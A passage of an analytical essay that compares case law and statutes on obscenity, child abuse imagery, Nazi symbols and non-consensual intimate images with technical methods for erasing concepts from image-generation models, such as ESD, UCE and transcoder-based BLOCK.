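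McLachlin read "artistic merit" to cover anything that could reasonably be viewed as art, however crude. She thought it irrational to acquit good artists and convict bad ones. A trial judge could consider the creator's intentions, expert opinion, the work's links to artistic traditions, and how it was produced, displayed or distributed. This reading avoids much of Justice Scalia's complaint about litigating taste, because a court only has to decide whether something is art, not how good it is. For medicine and education, the test was the purpose the material could objectively serve, regardless of why its owner wanted it.

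Context can also determine whether an image needs a defence at all. A family photograph of a child in the bath is normally innocent, but the Supreme Court of Canada observed that placing a photograph in an album of sexual pictures and adding a sexual caption could change its meaning.

Parliament narrowed the defence in 2005. The accused person's act must now have "a legitimate purpose" related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and must not pose "an undue risk of harm" to anyone under 18. The accused must point to some evidence for both parts, and the prosecution must then disprove at least one beyond reasonable doubt.

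In *R. v. Katigbak* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada applied both versions to the same collection. Police had found 628 abuse images and 30 video clips on Robert Katigbak's hard drive. He testified that he had gathered them over seven years to prepare an exhibition about the exploitation of children, which would use mannequins and not display the images. The trial judge believed him and acquitted him. An appeal court convicted him, and the Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

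Katigbak's artistic purpose could not help him under the old defence because the images themselves had no artistic merit. The new defence made his purpose relevant, but his sincerity was not enough. It also required an objective connection between his collecting and the exhibition, and between the exhibition and art.

The court also considered whether Katigbak's possession of the files posed an undue risk of harm to children. He had not protected them with a password, and he kept them among adult pornography on a computer that his father and brother used. At parties, 30 or 40 guests could have opened the files. The majority held that a risk is undue if the harm is objectively ascertainable and the danger to children is significant, and left the new trial to apply that test to the facts. Justices Louis LeBel and Morris Fish would have required more than the harm that possessing such images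 always involves. They gave poor security and easy access as examples, so password protection could affect whether the owner was guilty.

The defence therefore depends almost entirely on facts outside the image, but it does little to justify letting a generator keep producing such images. In *Sharpe*, McLachlin's examples of people who might lawfully possess them included prosecutors and researchers studying their effects. A new synthetic picture could not replace the existing evidence a prosecutor needs. A purpose exception is a stronger argument against erasure when the exempt person needs to make new pictures, as the cancer charity does.

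### Nazi symbols and terrorist propaganda

Legislators also use purpose exceptions for non-sexual material. Section 86a of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to distribute or publicly use the symbols of certain banned organisations, including the swastika, with a maximum sentence of three years. The ban does not apply when the use serves civic education, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. A newspaper can therefore print a photograph of a far-right marcher with a swastika flag, even though the marcher faces prosecution for carrying it.

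Sometimes the picture itself contains the necessary context. In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction of a mail-order seller whose goods carried crossed-out and smashed swastikas. The judges held that the offence does not cover a symbol shown in a way that makes opposition to Nazism obvious. An image classifier might learn to recognise a line through a swastika, but it could not tell a schoolbook's photograph of a Nazi rally from the same photograph on a neo-Nazi's website.

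Until August 2018, the German games industry's rating body, the USK, did not apply the exemption to video games and refused to rate those that contained swastikas, though films had shown them for decades. In *Wolfenstein II* (2017) the player fights Nazis, yet the German edition had no swastikas and its Hitler had no moustache. The publisher's changes had much the same result as erasing the concept from an image generator. The USK now considers case by case whether a game's use of the symbols serves art or another exempt purpose.

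The EU's regulation on terrorist content online has applied since June 2022. Hosting companies have one hour to remove terrorist content after a national authority orders them to. Material shared for "educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes", or to counter terrorism, does not count as terrorist content. Authorities must determine the "true purpose" of sharing it, considering the wording, the context, the potential for harm and any link to a listed terrorist group.

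The same execution video may be recruitment material when one account posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does. In 2017, YouTube took down thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria after it introduced new software to find extremist material. The regulation allows companies to use automated tools but requires safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification, to avoid removing lawful material. An engineer who erases a concept from a model cannot add such a check, because the model never produces a picture to review.

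### Facts each rule needs

A viewer can see from the image alone whether it contains a swastika or an act on the 2008 list, and can quite often tell that it was made to arouse. The other facts these rules require depend on who has the image, what work it appears in or who is likely to see it.

| Rule | Purpose | Audience | Surrounding work | Maker or holder | Risk of harm | Visible in the image |
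|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Obscene Publications Act 1959* | Public good | Likely readers or viewers | The whole article or item | Not central | Tendency to deprave and corrupt | What it shows |
| *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* | Apparent reason for making or extracting it; legitimate reason for having it | Not needed | Series or classified film | Participants have a defence | No separate test | The act; often the apparent purpose |
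| *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, section 62 | Apparent reason for making or extracting it | Not needed | Series or classified film | Not central | No separate test | What it shows; often the apparent purpose |
| Canadian obscenity law after *Butler* | Artistic need; public good | What Canadians would tolerate others seeing | The whole work | Motives irrelevant | Harm to society | Violence; sometimes degradation |
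| Canadian defence for images of children | Legitimate purpose, objectively linked to the act | Who else could gain access | Can be evidence of purpose | What the holder did | Undue risk to under-18s | Very little |
| German ban on Nazi symbols | Education, art, science, reporting or similar | Public use or distribution | Often decisive | Not central | No separate test | The symbol; sometimes opposition to it |
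| EU terrorist content regulation | True purpose of dissemination | The public | Context of the material | Links to a listed group | Potential for harm | What it shows |

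## Child sexual abuse images and intimate images made without consent

Purpose exceptions rest on the idea that a picture can do enough good to excuse what it shows. Judges and legislators give artistic or scientific value much less weight when a picture injures a particular person. A photograph of a child's abuse injures that child, and a fake nude of an office worker injures her, regardless of the picture's artistic merit.

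### Photographs of real children

Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan bookshop specialising in sexual material, sold two films of children to an undercover police officer. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscene films but convicted him under a second New York law, which banned distributing pictures of sexual conduct by children under 16 whether or not the pictures were obscene. New York's highest court reversed the conviction, partly because the law also covered medical and educational works that dealt realistically with adolescent sex.

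In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn that ruling. Justice Byron White's majority opinion began with the harm to the child. Using children in such films damages their health, and selling the films makes the damage worse because the films are a permanent record that keeps circulating. Sales also give producers a reason to make more. Producers work in secret, but sellers have to find customers, so White thought prosecuting sellers might be the only practical way to stop the abuse.

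The Miller test does not address harm to the child. A child can suffer exploitation in the making of a film whether or not the film appeals to an average person's prurient interest or is patently offensive, and a film with serious value can still record a crime. White quoted a New York legislator's remark that a work's literary or artistic value is "irrelevant to the child". States could therefore ban this material without proving any part of the Miller test or considering the work as a whole. In *Kois*, a newspaper article protected the photographs published with it, but an article would probably not protect a photograph of this kind.

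White also considered how the ban would affect artists and scientists, but he doubted that such scenes would often be an important part of a serious work. A director who needed one could cast an adult who looked younger, or perhaps simulate the scene, so the law reduced realism without ruling out any subject or idea. White limited the category to visual records of sexual conduct by children below a stated age. Drawings and written descriptions kept their protection unless they were obscene.

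White concluded that the harm within that category so outweighed the expression that courts did not need to weigh them case by case. Few parts of American speech law come as close to the reasoning behind concept erasure. But White's category depends on a real child's age and on sexual conduct, and he repeated in a footnote that the First Amendment protects nudity alone.

### Medical textbooks and *National Geographic*

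White accepted that New York's law might cover some valuable works, "ranging from medical textbooks to pictorials in the National Geographic". Under the overbreadth doctrine, courts strike down a whole law for covering protected speech only if the excess is substantial compared with the law's legitimate uses. White thought the valuable works were no more than a "tiny fraction" of what the law covered, so he left it in place and expected courts to deal with wrongly accused publishers case by case.

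The justices who wrote separately disagreed about how such a case should end. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor suggested that a state might be able to ban these pictures whatever their value, because the child suffers the same harm whether the community finds the result "edifying" or "tasteless". She also worried that an exception for valuable works would encourage officials to censor ideas they disliked. Justice Brennan replied that punishing someone over a picture with serious artistic, scientific or medical value would violate the First Amendment, and that the makers of such works are not a clandestine industry. Justice Stevens thought that even Ferber's two films could lawfully be shown to a legislative committee or a group of research scientists.

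O'Connor's argument is convincing when a photograph records abuse. It is weaker for a clinical photograph that a doctor took while treating a patient, and she conceded that textbook pictures might involve no exploitation and supply no illegal market. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how the picture was made, which the picture itself may not show.

*Ferber* gives a developer limited support for erasing "nudity" to prevent abuse images. Justice White tolerated the loss of valuable works because he expected it to be tiny and because a court could correct mistakes. Erasing nudity loses many more valuable works, and nobody can appeal the erasure. Erasing only the combination of children and sexual conduct would come much closer to the category White defined.

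### Possession at home

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court held that states may punish people for possessing abuse images of real children, even at home. Police had found four photographs of one or more naked boys in Clarence Osborne's home in Ohio. He argued that *Stanley v. Georgia* protected him, as it protects people who keep obscene films of adults. But Georgia had wanted to protect Stanley's mind from obscenity, which was not a legitimate reason to ban private possession. Ohio wanted to destroy a market that exploited children, and it could reasonably expect producers to make fewer images if fewer people were willing to own them. The justices also cited evidence that abusers show such images to other children to draw them into sex.

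As written, Ohio's law covered any picture of someone else's naked child, but it exempted anyone with a proper interest who used the picture for a "bona fide purpose", and anyone who knew that a parent or guardian had consented in writing. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that a law with these exemptions was substantially overbroad. Ohio's supreme court had already narrowed the law further, to lewd exhibitions and pictures that focus graphically on the genitals.

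Osborne nevertheless won a reversal because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they had to find the pictures lewd, according to Middle Tennessee State University's online First Amendment encyclopedia. Nudity alone was therefore not enough for a conviction, even for photographs of real children.

### Realistic pictures of children who do not exist

In the 1990s, members of Congress feared that computers would soon produce convincing abuse images without using a real child. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 therefore banned sexually explicit pictures of anyone who "appears to be" a minor, as well as those advertised in a way that "conveys the impression" that they showed a minor. A trade association for pornographers, the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and an erotic photographer challenged both provisions.

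The Supreme Court struck down both provisions in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the Act banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government could not rely on *Ferber*, because White's reasons concerned real children used in production. White had suggested young-looking adults and simulation as alternatives, and the Act banned both. The government could not rely on *Miller* either, because the Act ignored community standards and the value of the work.

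Kennedy wrote that the Act's wording covered a Renaissance painting of a scene from classical mythology. He also gave films as examples. Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet*, in which Juliet is 13, has inspired at least 40. In *Traffic*, a recent nominee for the Academy Award for Best Picture, a 16-year-old addict trades sex for drugs, and *American Beauty*, which had won the award, includes sexual relations between teenagers. The Supreme Court did not decide whether these films broke the law. It objected that a single graphic scene could expose a film's owner to severe punishment without a judge asking whether the film had any merit. In *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*, the ACLU, a civil-liberties group that had filed a brief in the case, added a picture in a psychology manual to these examples.

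Congress's provision on advertising shows that a rule about context can also be too broad. Under it, a misleading trailer could make a film with no sexual scenes involving minors count as child pornography. That classification stayed with the film permanently, so a later owner who had nothing to do with the trailer also committed a crime. In *Ginzburg*, by contrast, the advertising counted against the man who had paid for it.

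The government offered four further arguments, and Kennedy rejected them all:

- Abusers might use the pictures to seduce children. Kennedy answered that they might also use cartoons, video games or candy, and that the state can punish the abuser.
- The pictures might encourage paedophiles to commit crimes. The government had shown only a remote connection.
- Virtual pictures might sustain the market for real ones. Kennedy found this implausible, since few producers would risk prison by abusing children if computer images would do.
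- Prosecutors might struggle to prove that a real picture was real. He replied that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

A developer who erases an overbroad concept does very much what Kennedy's last answer forbids the government to do.

The challengers had not contested a separate ban on altering innocent photographs of real children to make them look sexual, so Kennedy did not rule on it. But he observed that such pictures affect the interests of real children and so are closer to those in *Ferber*. That is true even if the person who made the picture never touched or met the child, because the face is a real child's.

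Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers sexually explicit depictions of minors "of any kind" if they are obscene, even if the child does not exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a challenge to part of the Act from a man convicted over anime images. The judges reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. Oswalt (2025) notes that California's law on artificially created abuse images also refers to obscenity. The Miller test, including whether a work has serious value, therefore still matters for images of fictional children.

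### The *Anderegg* decision

Federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg under the 2003 Act with producing, distributing and possessing obscene AI-generated images of minors, and charged him separately with sending obscene material to a child under 16. They conceded that the images showed no actual child. The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge but not the other three. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit agreed with him.

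Prosecutors had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, so the case involved commerce as well as possession. The judges answered that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene images of adults. The judges replied that the decision had depended on where the man kept his films, not on what they showed.

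The government could still have won by showing that obscene virtual images deserve the same treatment as the photographs in *Osborne*, but it gave the reasons that Kennedy had rejected in 2002. He had allowed for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, and the prosecutors offered none. The judges looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of federal offenders convicted of possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But in 2012 it had reported that most research did not suggest that viewing such material causes people without other risk factors to commit sex offences.

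The panel admitted to "some misgivings" about applying the 2002 decision to modern image generators, but lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court. Judge John Lee, joined by Judge Joshua Kolar, wrote separately to ask the justices for guidance. He recalled that Justice Clarence Thomas had suggested in 2002 that if new technology made it impossible to prove that pictures showed real children, the government might be entitled to regulate a narrow category of lawful images as well. Lee cited experts who think that time may have come. Investigators can lose time searching for children who do not exist, and abusers can disguise real photographs as computer images.

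Lee also suggested that demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones, an argument the government had not made. The argument rests on researchers' discovery of hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. It needs more evidence, because a developer who copies images from the web in bulk does not necessarily pay anyone to produce more. If true, it would connect synthetic images to real victims in the way *Osborne* requires.

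American law now treats sexual images roughly as follows:

| Image | Sharing it | Keeping it at home | Main authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual conduct by a real child | Punishable, obscene or not | Punishable | *Ferber*, *Osborne* |
| Innocent photograph of a real child, altered to look sexual | Punishable under federal law | Punishable under federal law | The part of the 1996 Act that nobody challenged |
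| Fictional child, obscene | Punishable | Protected in the Seventh Circuit | 2003 Act, *Anderegg* |
| Fictional child, not obscene | Protected | Protected | *Free Speech Coalition* |
| Adults, obscene | Punishable | Protected | *Miller*, *Stanley* |

Two pictures from different rows can look identical. Pfefferkorn, in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, notes that prosecutors and courts must respect these distinctions, but expects online platforms, which have a legal duty to report abuse images, to report real and generated ones alike. Platforms have good reason to do so, because a mistaken report does far less harm than overlooking a child who is being abused.

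*Anderegg* may protect fewer people than it first appears to. Anyone who uses a generator to make an obscene image at home has produced it as well as possessed it, and the production charge against Anderegg survived. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether *Stanley* protects private production. If *Stanley* does not, the ruling will do little to protect people who make the images themselves.

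### Whether the Supreme Court should reconsider

In November 2026 the Supreme Court still had not given the guidance that Lee wanted. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) argues that *Anderegg* shows that the justices need to clarify the law on obscenity and virtual abuse images. The exception in the title is presumably the one for private possession. *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) concentrates on the 2002 decision and argues that the justices of that time could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images at the present scale, so their reasons at least deserve another look. *Virtual Vice* (Wilder, 2024) had already called for an urgent reassessment.

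Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* takes the opposite view of private possession. It welcomes the trial judge's ruling and stresses the continuing importance of *Stanley*. It warns that if a link to interstate commerce were enough to remove the protection, nothing would be left of the right to possess obscene material privately, because almost everything people own has crossed a state line.

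The disagreement is about whether the difficulty of catching people who own real abuse images justifies punishing someone for privately owning an image that shows no real child. The reformers have a fairly strong case about photorealistic images, because the problem of proof, which Kennedy could treat as mostly a prediction in 2002, is now a practical burden on investigators. Their case is much weaker for drawings and cartoons, which the 2003 Act also covers but which no investigator would mistake for photographs. The justices could allow states to punish possession of obscene images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children and leave the rest of *Stanley* alone. That would solve most of the government's problem, and a jury would still have to find that the image lacked serious value.

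### Consent and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Adults may generally make and share sexual pictures of themselves. The wrong is usually in publishing such pictures against the wishes of the person shown. Congress made this a federal crime in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act covers knowingly publishing, through an online service, images of sexual conduct or of exposed genitals, pubic areas, anuses or adult female nipples. It has separate rules for real photographs and for what it calls digital forgeries.

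To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

1. The picture shows an identifiable person, and a reasonable viewer could not distinguish it from a real picture of that person.
2. The person did not consent to its publication.
3. The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
4. What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
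5. The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

For a real photograph, the second element is instead that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. Agreeing to pose for a photograph, or sending one to a partner, does not count as agreeing to its publication.

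Consent is irrelevant when the person depicted is under 18. Prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. A parent who posts a picture of a toddler in the bath without such intent commits no offence under the Act. The maximum prison sentence is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three years for an image of a child.

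The fake image of the office colleague would probably meet every element if its maker posted it online. A generated picture in the cancer charity's leaflet meets hardly any of them, because it shows no identifiable person. If the charity used a photograph of a real patient, it would matter what she had agreed to and what she could expect.

The Act also exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith for medical education, diagnosis or treatment, or for another legitimate medical, scientific or educational purpose. A surgeon could send a patient's photograph to a specialist for a second opinion. Other exemptions cover police work, legal proceedings and attempts to help the person in the picture. There is no general exemption for art. A satirist who published a realistic fake nude of a president could argue that it concerned a public matter, but a painter who published one of a neighbour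 would have little defence. This seems right, since the neighbour's humiliation does not depend on the painter's skill.

Since May 2026, the second part of the Act has required platforms that host users' content to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The request must include a good-faith statement that the person did not consent. This part does not repeat the exemptions for medicine, science and education, or the element about public concern. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable, but one that ignores valid requests risks action by the Federal Trade Commission. EFF warned before the Act passed that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe. That risk is real, but a slower process would leave victims exposed while a fake image spread.

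State legislators have been adding their own rules. In 2025, Ohio updated its law on non-consensual pornography to cover a "fabricated sexual image" of an adult. Oswalt points out that Ohio had not yet clearly addressed AI-generated images of children, as some other states had.

### Facts about the person in the picture

Each of these offences depends on facts about a person that an image generator has little information about. Identity is the easiest to infer when a prompt contains a famous name. Erasing celebrities from a model would not protect an office worker harassed by a colleague, because the model probably never learned her face. The harasser supplies it by uploading a photograph or fine-tuning the model on pictures of her. A generator can also produce a stranger's likeness by accident, and the user and developer may never find out.

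A real person's age is a matter of record. A photograph taken the day before someone's eighteenth birthday can be a crime to possess, while a nearly identical one taken two days later can be lawful. An invented person has no date of birth, only an apparent age, and viewers may disagree about it. This was part of the problem with the 1996 Act, which exposed film-makers to prosecution if a jury thought an adult actor looked too young.

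A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Consent may be given in a contract, a text message or a conversation, and it may cover one use but not another. A woman might let a life-drawing class use a generated nude with her face but refuse to let anyone post it online. Erasing nudity from an image generator would stop it from making the picture she agreed to. A harasser might still be able to use it to make a realistic fake of her in a sexual act with her clothes on, which can also be an intimate image under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

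## How concept erasure changes a model

An engineer who changes a model's weights to prevent fakes of real people has to choose which concept to erase and what the model should generate instead. The main methods differ in how they define the replacement and which weights they change.

### Fine-tuning against the model's own predictions

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a 2023 method by Gandikota and colleagues, represents nudity as the difference between the noise the model predicts when prompted with "nudity" and the noise it predicts with no prompt. Ordinary guidance exaggerates this difference, while ESD trains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction.

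The engineer starts with two identical copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The copy in training begins to generate a picture of the concept, and the software stops it partway.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this half-finished picture twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once with no prompt.
3. The software combines the two predictions into a training target.
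4. The software adjusts the other copy so that its own prediction for the concept moves towards that target.

The training target is:

ε(x, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here x is the half-finished picture, t is the step at which the software stopped, and c is the concept in numerical form. The frozen copy predicts ε(x, t) without a prompt and ε(x, c, t) with the concept as the prompt. The expression in square brackets is therefore what the concept adds to the prediction. The number η (the Greek letter eta) sets how strongly to push the prediction in the opposite direction.

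Suppose that, at one point in the picture, the frozen copy predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.7 with "nudity", so the concept adds 0.2. If η is 1, the target is 0.3, which is as far below 0.5 as 0.7 is above it. If η is 3, the target is −0.1. After enough rounds, typing "nudity" steers the model away from nudity.

Gandikota and colleagues derived this target from a formula about probabilities:

new probability of x ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

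P(x) is the probability that the original model generates picture x, and P(c|x) is the probability that concept c describes that picture. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by P(c|x) makes a picture less likely the better it fits the concept.

The result also depends on which weights the engineer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt enter the network. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles, which users usually request by name. ESD-u changes the other layers, and they recommend it for nudity, which often appears when the prompt does not mention it. With η at 1, ESD-u reduced the number of pictures with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134, on the same 4,703 prompts they used to assess data filtering. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction to 92% but did considerably more damage to pictures of unrelated objects.

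ESD sometimes removes only the most distinctive part of a concept. When Gandikota and colleagues erased French horns, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised one fell from 99.6% to 0.4%. For churches, it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, and the altered model tended to keep drawing churches but without the crosses.

### Calculating the new weights directly

An overlapping team soon found a way to skip the training. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presented UCE, a method that calculates new weights from a formula in less than a minute.

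UCE changes only the cross-attention layers, which receive the prompt as lists of numbers called embeddings. Each layer multiplies an embedding by two matrices, or grids of weights. One product, the key, determines which parts of the picture a word affects, and the other, the value, determines what the word contributes there. UCE edits both matrices in the same way, so W₀ can stand for either original matrix and W for its edited version.

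The engineer lists the concepts to erase, which form the target set E, and the concepts to keep, which form the preserve set P. Each target also needs a replacement output, v. To erase the style of the painter Kelly McKernan, the engineer can use the original output for "art". For "nudity", the UCE team used the original output for an empty prompt. UCE then finds the matrix W that makes this total as small as possible:

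Σ_E ‖Wc − v‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc − W₀c‖²

The symbol Σ means "add up over the set", c is the embedding of each concept in turn, and the double bars measure the length of a vector. The first sum measures how far the targets end up from their replacements. The second measures how far the preserved concepts have moved from where they were. Statisticians call this a least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

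W = (Σ_E v cᵀ + Σ_P W₀ c cᵀ)(Σ_E c cᵀ + Σ_P c cᵀ)⁻¹

In this formula, cᵀ is the embedding written as a row instead of a column, and the exponent −1 means the inverse of the matrix in the second bracket.

That inverse exists only if the listed concepts together cover every direction in the space of embeddings, which a short list cannot do. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, therefore write the objective with a third term, λ₂‖W − W₀‖², which penalises any change to the matrix. This term guarantees that the inverse exists, according to *Empty SPACE* (2026), which introduces a successor to UCE that produces a matrix of mostly zeros. Gong and colleagues also multiply the second sum by a weight, λ₁, which lets an engineer choose how much preservation matters relative to erasure. They set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.1.

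### A two-dimensional example

Stable Diffusion's embeddings have 768 numbers each, but two are enough to show how erasing one concept can affect another. Let the original matrix W₀ be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The target e = (1, 0) stands for nudity, and p = (0, 1) stands for diagrams. The vector n = (0.8, 0.6) stands for an anatomical drawing, which has much in common with both. To erase nudity, the engineer wants a new matrix that sends e to (0, 0).

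Suppose first that the engineer preserves only p. The first bracket in the solution is then a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The second bracket is the identity matrix, so its inverse changes nothing. The new matrix W therefore equals the first bracket, so it deletes the first number of any vector and keeps the second. Nudity goes to (0, 0) and diagrams stay at (0, 1), as the engineer asked. But the anatomical drawing shrinks from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), losing everything it shared with nudity.

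The obvious remedy is to add the drawing to the preserve set. The first bracket then has rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.36), and the second has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.36). Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives W, which has rows (0.32, 0.24) and (0, 1).

| Concept | Original output | Preserving p | Preserving p and n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, e | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.32, 0) |
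| Diagrams, p | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 1) |
| Anatomical drawing, n | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |

The drawing recovers only half of what it lost, nudity returns at about a third of its original strength, and even the diagrams have shifted a little. This is still the best available compromise by UCE's measure, total squared error, which is 0.32 here, compared with 0.64 for keeping the previous matrix and 1 for leaving the model unedited.

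UCE cannot do better here because a matrix's output for a mixture is the weighted sum of its outputs for the parts. The drawing is 0.8 times nudity plus 0.6 times diagrams, so any matrix that sends nudity to zero and leaves diagrams alone must send the drawing to (0, 0.6). Raising λ₁, the weight on preservation, keeps more of the drawing but also more of nudity. Ignoring the third term, a λ₁ of 10 brings the drawing to about (0.70, 0.6) but leaves nudity at (0.82, 0), hardly erased. With λ₁ at 0.1, the value that Gong and colleagues chose, nudity falls to (0.04, 0) and the drawing to (0.24, 0.6).

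The problem is less severe in 768 dimensions than in two. The embedding of an anatomical drawing probably has some features that neither nudity nor diagrams share, and UCE could use these to preserve the drawing while erasing the target. But the more similar two embeddings are, the more UCE has to change the matrix to separate them, and the more it disturbs concepts on neither list. The engineer also has to think of the drawing in advance.

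### Substitutes and example pictures

ESD pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what should replace it. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, instead steer the model toward a chosen anchor concept, which should be similar to the target or a broader category that includes it. For the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, they chose "cat".

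They used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts about cats and had the original model generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts and trained the model to reduce this error:

‖ε(x, anchor, t) − ε(x, target, t)‖

The software holds the first prediction fixed and adjusts the second to match it, until a prompt for Grumpy Cat produces some other cat. Because the words "Grumpy Cat" include "cat", Kumari and colleagues also kept training the model on ordinary cats so that it could still generate them. The process takes about five minutes per concept. They had first trained the model to do badly on the target, but that also spoiled its pictures of closely related concepts.

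The choice of substitute determines what a user with a lawful request will get. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each prompt for the unwanted concept with a harmless version of the same scene, for example "a topless woman in garden" with "a woman in summer dress in garden". It then trains a small second network, the discriminator, to identify which kind of prompt an embedding came from, while training the text encoder to defeat it. Once the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two kinds, the rest of the generator has little information left from which to draw the unwanted version. A separate penalty keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to the originals.

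This takes seconds because only the text encoder changes. It also gives a sensible result for the garden scene. But if the cancer charity asked for a patient examining her breast, the same model would presumably show her clothed.

Words may also be a poor way to specify the target. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) erased nudity with ESD, gradually lengthening the list of words that described it. Erasure soon stopped improving, while other pictures got worse. The nude pictures that altered models still produced were much more similar to the original model's pictures of nudity than to the word "nudity".

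Li and colleagues therefore used both words and pictures. Their method keeps ESD's training target, but c stands for a word together with pictures that the model generated from it. Since a picture contains more than its subject, they use the word to pick out the relevant part. In a picture of a church, for example, this selects the cross and the Gothic windows and leaves out the trees.

### Add-on modules

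An engineer can also leave the original weights unchanged and add a component to the model, commonly an adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights whose output is added to that of an existing layer. Training an adapter takes fewer resources than training the layer, and each concept can have its own. Kim and Qi describe MACE, a method that combines adapters with edits to the cross-attention weights and can erase up to 100 concepts. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) starts with several models, each specialized in erasing one concept, and trains a single adapter to reproduce what all of them do.

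Other modules change the signals passing through the network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents something a person could name, so an engineer can find the features for a concept and turn them off.

An attached module leaves the original model intact underneath. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, consider this a serious limitation for open-weight models and build the module into the network instead. They noticed that the leading image generators all pass the prompt through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the part that draws. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a "transcoder":

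z = TopK(Ax + a), y = Bz + b

Here x is the signal from the text encoder, and z is a much longer list of features. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. The matrices A and B and the vectors a and b are weights, which the software adjusts until the output y matches that of the original layer. The engineer then finds the features that are active for the target and redirects them. The transcoder learns from text signals alone, so training it doesn't require running the full generator.

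Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK on artists' styles and everyday objects. On FLUX.1-dev, it removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than competing methods. They describe the change as permanent, but someone with a copy of the weights can often reverse an erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) criticises existing work for paying too little attention to whether erasure lasts.

### Filtering the training data

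In filtering, a classifier scores every training picture for how explicit it looks, the developer discards those above a threshold, and the model learns from the rest. The choice of threshold greatly affects the result. For an early model called GLIDE, OpenAI removed every picture that contained a person.

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered its training data, with the earlier version 1.4. Across four sets of prompts, version 2.1 produced only about 2% fewer pictures showing nudity, violence or horror. Gong and colleagues found a larger reduction for nudity alone, from 646 exposed body parts to 485. Version 2.1 had a looser filter than version 2.0, which partly explains these modest results.

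Erasure takes far less computation than retraining on filtered data. On a single processor, Chen and colleagues needed about two minutes to erase a concept with UCE and under seven with ESD. Their slowest method took ten hours because it repeatedly searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and trains against them.

Filtering could preserve some of the context that the law relies on, an advantage researchers seldom mention. A picture from the web usually comes with a caption and a web address, so a developer could in principle keep illustrations from a medical journal and discard pictures from a pornographic site. But this context applies only to the training pictures, and a model that has learned anatomy from a journal can use it in a picture for any purpose.

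### Which models researchers test

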